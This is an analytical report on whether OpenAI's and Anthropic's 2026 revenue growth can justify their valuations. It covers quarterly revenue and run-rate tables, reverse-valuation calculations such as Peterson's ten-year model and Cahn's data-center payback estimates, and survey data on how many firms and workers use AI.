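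OpenAI's revenue growth has already surged and then slowed once. Epoch AI tested whether the company's revenue was better fitted by one exponential or by two joined end to end, and two fitted better even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. Revenue grew at 13.8× a year from March to December 2023, in the months after OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions, and at 3.2× a year from then until August 2025. You and Bye think the 2026 surge may have a similar explanation. On this reading, coding agents became good enough to pay for at about the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and the surge could end as quickly as ChatGPT's did.

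Stacked S-curves therefore fit the history better than a smooth exponential or a single S-curve. They are also the least useful of the three for forecasting, because we can't infer the date or size of a third wave from the first two. You and Bye suggest that the next wave could come from agents that carry out large projects, or from office work outside programming. They distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning the spread of their use, which usually slows within a few years. If each model improvement sets off its own round of diffusion, revenue can keep growing as long as models improve. But if frontier AI as a whole is going through a single round, successive improvements will add less and less revenue.

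### Anthropic's slowdown and October rebound

Anthropic's accounts are the most reliable recent evidence because they record revenue already earned. The table's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the total for the first nine months, both from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Dollars added |
|---|---|---|---|
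| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

The fall in growth from 144 to 47 percent made headlines in November, including *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter, updated IPO* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts explain a little of the fall. Without the roughly $600 million they cost, growth would have been about 52 percent.

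People who trust the trend can answer that growth of 47 percent a quarter still multiplies revenue by 4.6 over a year, about the rate at which the two labs' combined revenue grew in 2025. Anthropic also grew by almost exactly 47 percent in the last quarter of 2025, just before the surge. On this view, Anthropic returned to its earlier pace in the third quarter after an exceptional half-year.

There is good reason to distrust any revenue ceiling estimated from only a few quarters of data. The last column shows that Anthropic added fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, which sceptics can read as a sign that its revenue has passed the midpoint of an S-curve, after which it adds fewer dollars each quarter. An S-curve fitted to the first three quarters of 2026 levels off at about $78 billion a year, but Anthropic's run rate passed that level in October. The fit was never strong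 evidence, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can go through most sets of three points.

The run rate shows this growth in more detail. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements through May. The July figure comes from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and the last two figures come from Ehsan.

| Date (2026 unless stated) | Run rate | Average monthly growth since previous date |
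|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| May | $47 billion | about 45% |
| End of July | $65 billion | about 13% |
| End of September | $71 billion | about 4.5% |
| End of October | $81 billion | 14% |

Growth nearly stopped by late summer and then recovered, a pattern that is not visible in the quarterly total. One good month can produce a jump like October's, and if summer holidays depressed August, as they may have, part of the jump was a return to normal. Averaging the three months from the end of July to the end of October evens out some of this and gives growth of 7.6 percent a month, which would multiply revenue by 2.4 in a year. That is much slower than in the spring, but a lab that kept it up would still pass $1 trillion in 2029.

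Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers it already had. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Increases like these are hard to repeat. A firm whose bill went from $100,000 to $900,000 would have to pay $8.1 million next year to grow at the same rate, and by then it would probably be scrutinizing the spending.

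### OpenAI's autumn plateau

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its growth from the second quarter at 50 percent, slightly faster than Anthropic's. OpenAI's run rate then stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, the latest date for which either lab's figures are available.

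Until then OpenAI had followed its old trend closely. Starting from $13 billion in August 2025, growth of 3.2× a year would give about $42 billion in August 2026, when the press was reporting more than $40 billion. The same trend would give $61 billion at the end of November. OpenAI reportedly fell 20 percent short of its internal expectations, which implies that it had expected about $62 billion, so it seems to have planned for the trend to continue. Some of the shortfall against the trend reflects the Microsoft revenue that OpenAI no longer receives, but that doesn't explain two months without growth.

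People familiar with OpenAI's results put much of the blame on its newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini writes that several early testers disliked it and that one preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that the technology's economic potential was still at a very early stage. The doubling is impressive, but it happened before the plateau, so it isn't evidence about the plateau.

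People who trust the trend see this as one company's disappointing product in a market where customers can easily switch. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was gaining users at the same time. The two labs' combined total partly supports this view. It rose from about $121 billion at the end of September to $131 billion a month later, and all of the increase came from Anthropic. That is growth of 8 percent in a month, which would multiply the total by 2.6 if it continued for a year. So far in 2026, the total has grown 4.4 times, nearly matching its growth in 2025.

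Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI's revenue stopped growing even though it has more than a billion weekly users and its older models didn't get any worse in October. This counts against You and Bye's argument that diffusion would keep revenue rising even without better models. It doesn't refute the argument, which was about the whole industry, because OpenAI's customers had better models to switch to. But it does suggest that a lab has to keep producing models people like in order to grow, and that diffusion alone may not raise its revenue much.

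### How earlier companies grew

Very few companies have grown like this at any size. Morgan Stanley (2026) examined American companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in today's money, between 1950 and 2024. Across 18,897 five-year periods, sales grew by an average of 7 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. By comparison, the bank calculated that OpenAI would have to grow by 108 percent a year to go from its 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion to $145 billion in 2029.

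Bigger companies are a closer comparison. Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within a decade, according to The Decoder. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. Other companies, such as the Covid vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, reached $10 billion quickly and then stalled. Neither has passed $40 billion.

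Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months passed $10 billion in about April 2026 and reached $35 billion in September. It will pass $50 billion by the end of the year even if monthly revenue stays at October's rate, so Anthropic is about to overtake Moderna and Cheniere. If Goldman Sachs is right that Anthropic's revenue will be $136 billion in 2027, its twelve-month revenue will have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than two years.

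The research company FutureSearch argues that companies were already taking less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. The list includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so it can't show how often fast-growing companies do. But it does make the AI labs' growth look more like an extreme case of an existing trend than a freak event.

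The base rates would have badly underestimated both labs' growth so far. Anthropic's recognized revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, inside Morgan Stanley's range, and it took in seven times that in the first nine months of 2026. That is a good reason not to apply the 7 percent average to them, but a weaker reason to expect the next few years to look like the last few, because each further doubling requires as much new spending as all the previous ones combined. The $10 billion that Anthropic added to its run rate in October is already more than its entire run rate at the end of 2025.

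### Results that would favor one curve over another

Anthropic is now a public company, so it should publish its fourth-quarter revenue early in 2027. Its quarterly growth rate will probably be lower again. If the run rate stayed at October's level through December, revenue would be about $20 billion, up 19 percent on the third quarter. If the run rate kept growing by 14 percent a month, revenue would be about $23 billion, up 37 percent. To match the third quarter's 47 percent growth, the run rate would have to grow by 21 percent in both November and December. Revenue near $20 billion would suggest that October's growth was a one-off and support the case that revenue is close to a ceiling, while $23 billion or more would suggest that another period of rapid growth had started.

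The steepest exponential path for Anthropic's revenue already looks unlikely. In February, Walker (2026) asked in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* whether the company's run rate would reach $150 billion by January 2027. That would now require growth of about 23 percent a month. Tenfold growth over the year is still achievable, and would require a run rate of $90 billion at the end of December.

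OpenAI's next quarterly figure could instead overstate its growth. If its run rate stays at $50 billion after September, its fourth-quarter revenue will still be $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter. Its run rate in the new year will be more informative. If the unverified projection of $105 billion refers to 2027 revenue, and OpenAI starts that year at a run rate of $50 billion, that rate must nearly quadruple in twelve months to reach it.

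For the two labs together, You and Bye's marker of $300 billion by August 2027 requires growth of about 9 percent a month, slightly more than in October. Staying on that path through the spring would be evidence for a lasting exponential or a large new wave. The source of the money is the easiest way to tell those two apart, since a new wave should bring a burst of spending on something other than coding, probably soon after a particular product goes on sale. Under a single S-curve, a popular new model from one lab would draw customers from the other, and the combined total would hardly change.

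## The case that required revenues exceed likely demand

Sceptics usually start from what investors have paid. Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading, November 19, at a price that valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). A share is a claim on future profits, so that price makes sense only if Anthropic eventually earns very large profits. Sceptics use reverse valuations to work out how much revenue those profits would require, then argue that customers are unlikely to spend that much.

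The simplest version of the case uses the ratio of a company's market value to its yearly profit. Companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, trade at about 34 times their past year's profit and 25 times their expected profit over the next year. Gerut (2026) calculates in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that a $2 trillion company valued at those ratios would earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year.

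The revenue needed to earn such a profit depends on the profit margin. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in its last fiscal year. At that margin, Anthropic would need $106 billion to $142 billion of revenue, not far above its current run rate of $81 billion. Amazon kept about 11 cents, and at that margin Anthropic would need roughly $540 billion to $720 billion.

### Peterson's ten-year calculation

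Anthropic is years away from profits on that scale, so a more careful calculation has to allow for growth. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, started from the prices investors paid in two funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. He then solved for the revenue each company would need in the tenth year:

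λ*P* = Σ [*R*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*] + *q* × *R*(*T*) × *m*(*T*) × (1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)^*T*]

The sum covers the cash the company generates in years 1 to *T*. The second term, called the terminal value, covers everything after that.

- *P* is the price of the whole company, and λ is the fraction of it that the business's operations have to justify. Peterson mostly sets λ to 1.
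- *T* is the number of years, here ten.
- *R*(*t*) is revenue in year *t*. It grows by a constant percentage from the current run rate, *R*(0), to *R*(*T*), which is the unknown.
- *m*(*t*) is the cash margin, the fraction of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. It rises in equal steps from *m*(0) to *m*(*T*).
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. At 15 percent, $100 arriving in ten years is worth about $25 today, and at 10 percent it is worth about $39.
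- *g* is the yearly growth of cash flow after year *T*, which continues forever.
- *q* is the fraction of the terminal value that counts. Setting it to 1 counts all of it.

In Peterson's reference case, the discount rate is 15 percent, the cash margin rises from −10 percent to 25 percent, and cash flow grows by 2 percent a year after year ten. Under these assumptions, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten (about 2036) and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. A more lenient case, with a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent margin, lowers the requirements to $347 billion and $386 billion.

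In the reference case, OpenAI's terminal value is about $640 billion today, or 75 percent of the $852 billion price. A quarter of $1,321 billion is $330 billion of cash in year ten, which grows to $337 billion in year eleven. Dividing that by *r* − *g*, or 0.13, gives about $2,590 billion, the year-ten value of all later cash. Dividing again by 1.15^10, or 4.05, converts this to today's value. The same steps in the lenient case give about $680 billion, or 80 percent of the price.

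Investors at these prices are therefore paying mainly for what the labs will earn after 2036. Fast growth over the next few years would not justify the price if competitors then caught up and took the profits. The labs have been overtaking one another every few months, so it is uncertain whether these two will still be highly profitable in the 2040s.

Peterson varied the assumptions to see which ones matter most.

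| Assumptions | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case (15% discount rate, 25% margin) | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both changes (the lenient case) | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
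| Only half the terminal value counts | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |
| Operations worth 75% of the price | $0.98 trillion | $1.09 trillion |

Neither main case is absurd, but the lenient one assumes a high cash margin. For comparison, Peterson calculates that the business software company ServiceNow turns 34.5 percent of its revenue into cash, and the consulting firm Accenture 15.6 percent. Counting stock-based pay as a cost lowers those figures to 19.7 and 12.6 percent. For a lab that also has to keep training new models, 25 percent would be a good result. The 10 percent discount rate is easier to defend because other analysts use similar rates. A 10 percent discount rate and a 25 percent margin seem the most reasonable combination, and they require combined revenue of $1.2 trillion a year from the two labs.

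The headline price may overstate the value that the operations have to justify, for example because investors' preferred shares can carry protections that other shares lack. That would lower the requirement, as the last row of the table shows. However, the early cash flows assumed in the reference case may make the requirement too low. That case has OpenAI generating $14.6 billion of cash over the first five years, whereas the company reportedly expects to burn $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. When Peterson included losses of that size in the calculation, the year-ten requirement rose to $1.63 trillion in the reference case and $443 billion in the lenient case.

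### The share of world AI spending

Peterson compared these requirements with what customers might spend. He supposed that by 2036 people and firms worldwide would spend $2 trillion, $5 trillion or $10 trillion a year on AI software and services, including payments for finished work, and calculated the share that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to receive. Together, the two labs need $2.79 trillion in the reference case and $733 billion in the lenient case.

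| World spending in 2036 | Share needed, reference case | Share needed, lenient case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

Each share is the fraction of customers' spending that reaches model makers, multiplied by the fraction of that money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose half of all spending reaches model makers and the rest goes to software firms, consultants and resellers. With $5 trillion of spending, the two labs could not meet the reference requirement even if they received all of model makers' revenue. In the lenient case, they would need about 29 percent of that revenue, far less than their current share.

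Peterson assumed the three spending totals rather than forecasting them, so the test depends on which one is realistic. He cites the research firm Gartner, which expects $1.04 trillion of spending on AI software and services in 2026. From there, spending would have to grow by 7 percent a year to reach $2 trillion in 2036, 17 percent to reach $5 trillion and 25 percent to reach $10 trillion. Growth of 17 percent looks quite achievable, but Gartner's categories are broader than Peterson's and may count some money twice. Customers now spend about $200 billion on generative AI, and reaching $5 trillion from that base would take growth of 38 percent a year.

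Peterson's reference case requires revenue of $2.79 trillion in 2036, equal to 5.6 percent of the world's wages today, and his lenient case requires 1.5 percent. Wages and prices will both be higher by 2036. His figures are not adjusted for inflation, so if prices rise 2.5 percent a year, $2.79 trillion in 2036 would buy what about $2.2 trillion buys today.

Share prices have also risen since the funding rounds. Peterson repeated the calculation with valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI, based on reports of a planned funding round, and $2 trillion for Anthropic. The two labs would then need $5.37 trillion in revenue in the reference case, more than the entire $5 trillion market, or $1.41 trillion in the lenient case.

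### Anthropic at $2 trillion

The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) conclude in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that Anthropic would need $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. That is $80 billion more than Google's current annual revenue and more than twice Meta's. It is also more than 14 times Google's inflation-adjusted revenue five years after its IPO.

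The stated assumptions imply required revenue of $638 billion, not $519 billion. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, a $2 trillion company has to be worth $3.22 trillion in five years. At 21.3 times profit, the ratio for large American technology companies, it would have to earn $151 billion. A 30 percent operating margin taxed at 21 percent leaves 23.7 percent of revenue as profit, and $151 billion divided by 0.237 is $638 billion.

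Bernstein and Cummings don't explain the difference. Their figure of $519 billion would fit a starting price of about $1.63 trillion, within the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion they expected for the share sale. They also describe $251 billion as half of the requirement, although half of $519 billion is about $260 billion. The larger figure of $638 billion makes their case stronger, since it is about $200 billion more than Google makes now. Anthropic ended its first day at $1.75 trillion, for which the same method gives about $560 billion.

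Their 30 percent operating margin is also generous, because the median for large technology companies is 23.9 percent. At that margin, a $2 trillion price would require about $800 billion of revenue.

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Aswath Damodaran estimates that Anthropic would need $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue to justify a $2 trillion price if the AI market takes ten years to mature. He assumes a 30 percent after-tax margin and a 10 percent cost of capital. Peterson's formula gives a similar figure, about $1.1 trillion, under the same two assumptions. If the market takes 15 years to mature, Damodaran's estimate rises to nearly $2 trillion, because investors who wait longer need a larger payoff. He also estimates that AI companies as a group, at a combined price of $5 trillion and a 20 percent margin, would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years.

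PitchBook's earlier paper, *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue by 2030 to justify the lower price of $965 billion. It assumed that Anthropic would reach its mature margin of 30 to 35 percent within about four years and that investors would want a 12 percent return.

Much of the wide variation among the estimates comes from when they assume a lab will mature. A lab that matures in five years needs less revenue than one that matures in ten, because investors wait less time for their money. With a five-year horizon, Peterson's reference case requires revenue of $727 billion for OpenAI and $815 billion for Anthropic at the funding-round prices. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 98 percent a year to reach that level, and Anthropic's by 77 percent. Investors need revenue close to a trillion dollars around 2030 only on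 these shorter schedules.

### What the data centers have to earn

Another version of the argument is based on the revenue needed to pay for the computers rather than on share prices. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has published an estimate of that revenue every year since 2023. He doubles Nvidia's yearly sales of data-center chips, because buildings, power and other equipment cost about as much as the chips. He then doubles the result to allow a 50 percent margin for the companies that sell AI to customers.

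In the first essay, *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn started with $50 billion of Nvidia sales, which implied $100 billion of data-center spending and $200 billion of revenue to pay for it. The table compares his estimates with the leading labs' revenue at the time.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly chip sales | Revenue needed | Leading labs' yearly revenue | Needed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion (OpenAI) | 200 |
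| June 2024 | about $150 billion | $600 billion | $3.4 billion (OpenAI) | 176 |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion | $10 billion (OpenAI) | 84 |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | about $100 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 15 |

The gap between required and actual revenue has grown from about $200 billion to $1.4 trillion, but actual revenue has risen much faster in percentage terms. Including Anthropic in the last row exaggerates the improvement. With OpenAI alone, the ratio of required to actual revenue would be about 37, still less than half of what it was a year earlier.

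Cahn's own gaps were smaller, at $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024 (Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*). He had assumed billions of dollars in AI revenue for each of several companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. A year later, in Sequoia's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, he said those guesses had probably been too high. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), he is more impressed by the labs, writing that AI coding has made it clearer how the data centers could pay for themselves and that Anthropic's growth should leave everyone in awe.

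The $1.5 trillion is the revenue needed to justify about $750 billion of spending on AI infrastructure, although Fernholz (2026), in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, describes it as the spending itself. That revenue would be earned over the chips' whole working life, so comparing it with one year's sales, as the table does, overstates the gap.

If chips earn money for five years, those bought in 2026 have to bring in $300 billion a year. Cahn puts the total requirement since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year over five years, which is about three times what customers now spend on generative AI. If companies kept spending at the 2026 level for five years, five years' worth of chips would be in use at once and would have to bring in $1.5 trillion a year. The payback argument therefore requires trillion-dollar revenue only if the building boom continues,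 and companies can slow it if customers don't appear.

Companies also use some of the chips to earn money that doesn't appear as AI revenue. Meta, for example, uses them to choose which advertisements to show. But Cahn expects his method to understate the required revenue from now on, because memory is getting more expensive and Nvidia's sales don't include chips that Google and others design for themselves.

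After the first essay, critics compared data centers to railroads, arguing that traffic would come once they were built. Cahn agreed that it probably would, but doubted that the owners would profit. Someone who owns the only track between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge what they like, while data center owners compete to sell similar computing time. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones come out, whereas track lasts. Cahn expected overbuilding to hurt investors and help start-ups, which would get cheap computing. This conclusion is convenient for him because Sequoia funds start-ups, but earlier investment booms support it.

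### Whether the labs can grow into their prices

Optimists reply that the required growth is slow by the labs' standards. Anthropic's revenue has to grow by 41 percent a year and OpenAI's by 49 percent in Peterson's reference case, and by 23 and 31 percent in the lenient case. Anthropic grew by 47 percent in the third quarter alone. With Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion and its October run rate of $81 billion, Peterson's formula gives required growth of about 42 percent a year in the reference case, to revenue of $2.7 trillion, and 24 percent in the lenient case, to $700 billion.

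The labs are also ahead of schedule. On Peterson's reference path to a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have about $72 billion of yearly revenue in spring 2027, a level it passed in October 2026. The path reaches $109 billion in spring 2028 and $165 billion a year later. Anthropic's forecast for calendar 2028 is higher than both, at $190 billion to $200 billion, and investors have been using it to price the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). OpenAI's target of $350 billion in 2030 would meet the lenient requirement for its March price about six years early, unless its losses along the way are as large as it expects.

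Optimists also cite the size of the market, but this adds little to their case because nobody has offered to pay the $30 trillion that Anthropic described in August as the addressable market for AI. Peterson's $2.79 trillion would be only 9 percent of that figure.

Sceptics' better argument about growth is that the labs must sustain it for a long time. Growth of 42 percent a year for ten years multiplies revenue by 33. Very few large companies have grown nearly that fast for that long, and we can infer little about 2033 from Anthropic's recent quarters. Higher revenue now brings the labs closer to the revenue they need in year ten, but Peterson found that doubling their starting revenue lowers that requirement by only 2 or 3 percent.

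The revenue needed to justify a share price also rises with that price. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) reported that in June the economist Noah Smith thought about 20 times sales was relatively conservative for a company growing by around 130 percent a quarter. Anthropic's first-day value was about 22 times its run rate, although its quarterly growth had fallen to 47 percent. Between May and November its revenue rose by about 72 percent and its price by 81 percent, so the extra revenue brought it no closer to justifying its price.

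Falling prices make the required revenues harder to reach. An essay in Fortune (2026) estimates that competition from open-weight models is cutting the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year, which limits the margins any lab can sustain. If the labs' prices fell that fast, usage would have to double to almost triple every year for revenue to grow 42 percent. Lower revenue from each task would also make a 40 percent margin harder to reach. Sceptics add that large bills are coming due regardless of demand, since Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing.

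Peterson suggests that investors may be counting on other income, such as advertising, royalties on new drugs, or stakes in businesses that use AI. This would reduce the revenue the labs need from selling access to their models. Subscriptions and business seats would probably supply only a small part of that revenue. So far the alternatives are small or uncertain. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generates $10.9 billion of cash a year, about 3 percent of what either lab needs in year ten of the reference case. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo put a product on sale, but the companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

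These calculations estimate the revenue investors need, not demand, and customers have no reason to consider investors' needs when deciding how much AI to buy. To show that required revenue exceeds likely demand, sceptics also need a demand forecast. Peterson's three spending totals are the closest thing to one here. The reference case is impossible with $2 trillion of spending, and difficult but possible with $10 trillion.

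Share prices could also prove far too high even if revenue grows enormously. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that if Anthropic's revenue reached only $251 billion by 2031, about what Meta makes now, a $2 trillion valuation would halve. In PitchBook's pessimistic case, Anthropic's revenue reaches $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030, about twice what it is today, but weak margins make the company worth 70 to 81 percent less than its May price of $965 billion.

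## How many people and firms use AI, and how heavily

A trillion-dollar forecast depends on both how many people and firms use AI and how much each of them uses. On the number of users, optimists point out that about three-quarters of American firms still don't use AI and conclude that the market is at an early stage, while sceptics point out that more than a billion people already use a chatbot every week and question how many potential users are left.

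OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and an annual revenue run rate of about $50 billion, or $42 per user, including revenue from business customers. About 6 billion people are online, but more than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. If everyone else online became a user and brought in $42 a year, OpenAI's annual revenue would be roughly $200 billion. The new users would probably bring in less, since many live in countries where a $20 monthly subscription is a large expense.

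The two leading labs would need 7.6 times their current combined revenue to reach $1 trillion. Revenue per user would have to nearly double if they had four times as many users, or nearly quadruple if they had twice as many.

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI from far fewer users. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4 percent of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. By Sacra's figures, about 11,900 customers accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230.

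The number of firms that haven't signed up for AI services is a poor guide to future revenue. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, the technology analyst Ben Bajarin wrote "We are so early" and pointed to 300 million businesses outside China that spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). That averages about $5,000 each, so most of them would be small customers.

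### Chatbot users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* at the end of September. Percentage growth has slowed sharply, from eightfold over about two years to 50 percent over the latest year. But OpenAI has added roughly 350 to 400 million users a year throughout, so growth has been closer to linear than exponential.

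Google's Gemini app grew at a similar pace, from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in a year, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so it is easier to inflate than a weekly one. Many people also use both products, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

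The share of US adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36 percent in August 2024 to 50 percent in November 2025, according to survey data in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). That share can at most double, so the room for new US users is already limited.

### What surveys of firms and workers measure

The Census Bureau publishes the most representative figures for American firms. It surveys a different part of its sample of about 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. It originally asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees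 Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function.

| Date | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Late 2026 | Any business function | About 25% |

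The first three figures come from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, and the May figure comes from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Fortune reported the latest figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The new wording probably accounts for most of the jump in autumn 2025. Since then, the share has risen about 8 percentage points in a year.

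Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that early in 2025 about 9 percent expected to use AI by midyear, and the actual share in June matched. In the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, slightly below the share that reported using it late in the year.

The Census Bureau's headline figure weights all firms equally, regardless of size. Weighting them by number of employees raised the share using AI from under 20 percent to 32 percent in the spring, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). In early May, about 37 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, use rose among firms with 20 or more employees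 but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

The differences between industries are larger. In May, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI. By December, the share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, a narrower group. Agriculture, transportation and construction lag behind, according to national data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

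Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, found that 46.6 percent of businesses in its data pay for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the difference to the bureau's old question. But the new question raised the official figure by only about 7 percentage points, out of a gap of about 37.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who is in the sample. Ramp's data cover only companies that chose its software, which are likely to be younger and more technical than the average business. The two methods also count different things. Card statements show a subscription even if nobody used it that fortnight, but they don't show staff use of free chatbots. Census answers depend on how much the respondent knows about colleagues' use of AI. The Census sample is the better guide to how many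 firms have yet to adopt AI.

Surveys of workers produce still higher figures. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). These figures can be consistent with 25 percent of firms using AI, because large firms employ a disproportionate share of workers and some people use AI without telling their employer. The gap between 53 and 16 percent matters more for revenue, since someone who uses AI a few times a year counts as a user but earns a lab almost nothing.

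Firms that use AI often use it narrowly. TechInformed reports that nearly 60 percent of them use it in only one to three business functions. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), likewise cites surveys in which use remains shallow even where many firms report adopting AI.

### How much more each customer uses

Intensity of use has grown much faster. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of tokens OpenAI's models generated for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large employers, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold. Those firms therefore accounted for about half of the added usage, or nearly three of the six tokens added for every token in June.

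Usage also accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. This timing suggests that OpenAI's models or products improved, because learning alone would have accelerated usage at different times, depending on when each firm signed up. The next increase may therefore depend on another improvement.

The study has two important limits. Its five authors all worked for OpenAI, as employees or paid contractors, and it excludes API use, where much of the heaviest consumption is. Heavier use doesn't raise revenue from flat-price seats. Anthropic benefits more directly from heavier use, because metered usage supplied 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

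The table compares these rates of growth, converted to a full year where necessary.

| Measure | Observed change | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| US workers using generative AI at work (Federal Reserve) | 33% to 41% in 15 months | 1.2× |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% to about 25% in roughly a year | 1.4× |
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | 800 million to 1.2 billion in a year | 1.5× |
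| Monthly users of Gemini | 650 million to 1 billion in a year | 1.5× |
| Tokens at firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise (Chatterji and colleagues) | Nearly 4× in nine months | About 6× |

Some token figures exaggerate how fast AI use is growing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reports eightfold ChatGPT Enterprise usage growth* (2025) relays a claim that organizations using OpenAI's API consumed 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier. Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes while working toward an answer. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only a few months before that year began, so the starting count was very small. TechBriefly adds that some of the increase could come from experiments with no lasting value.

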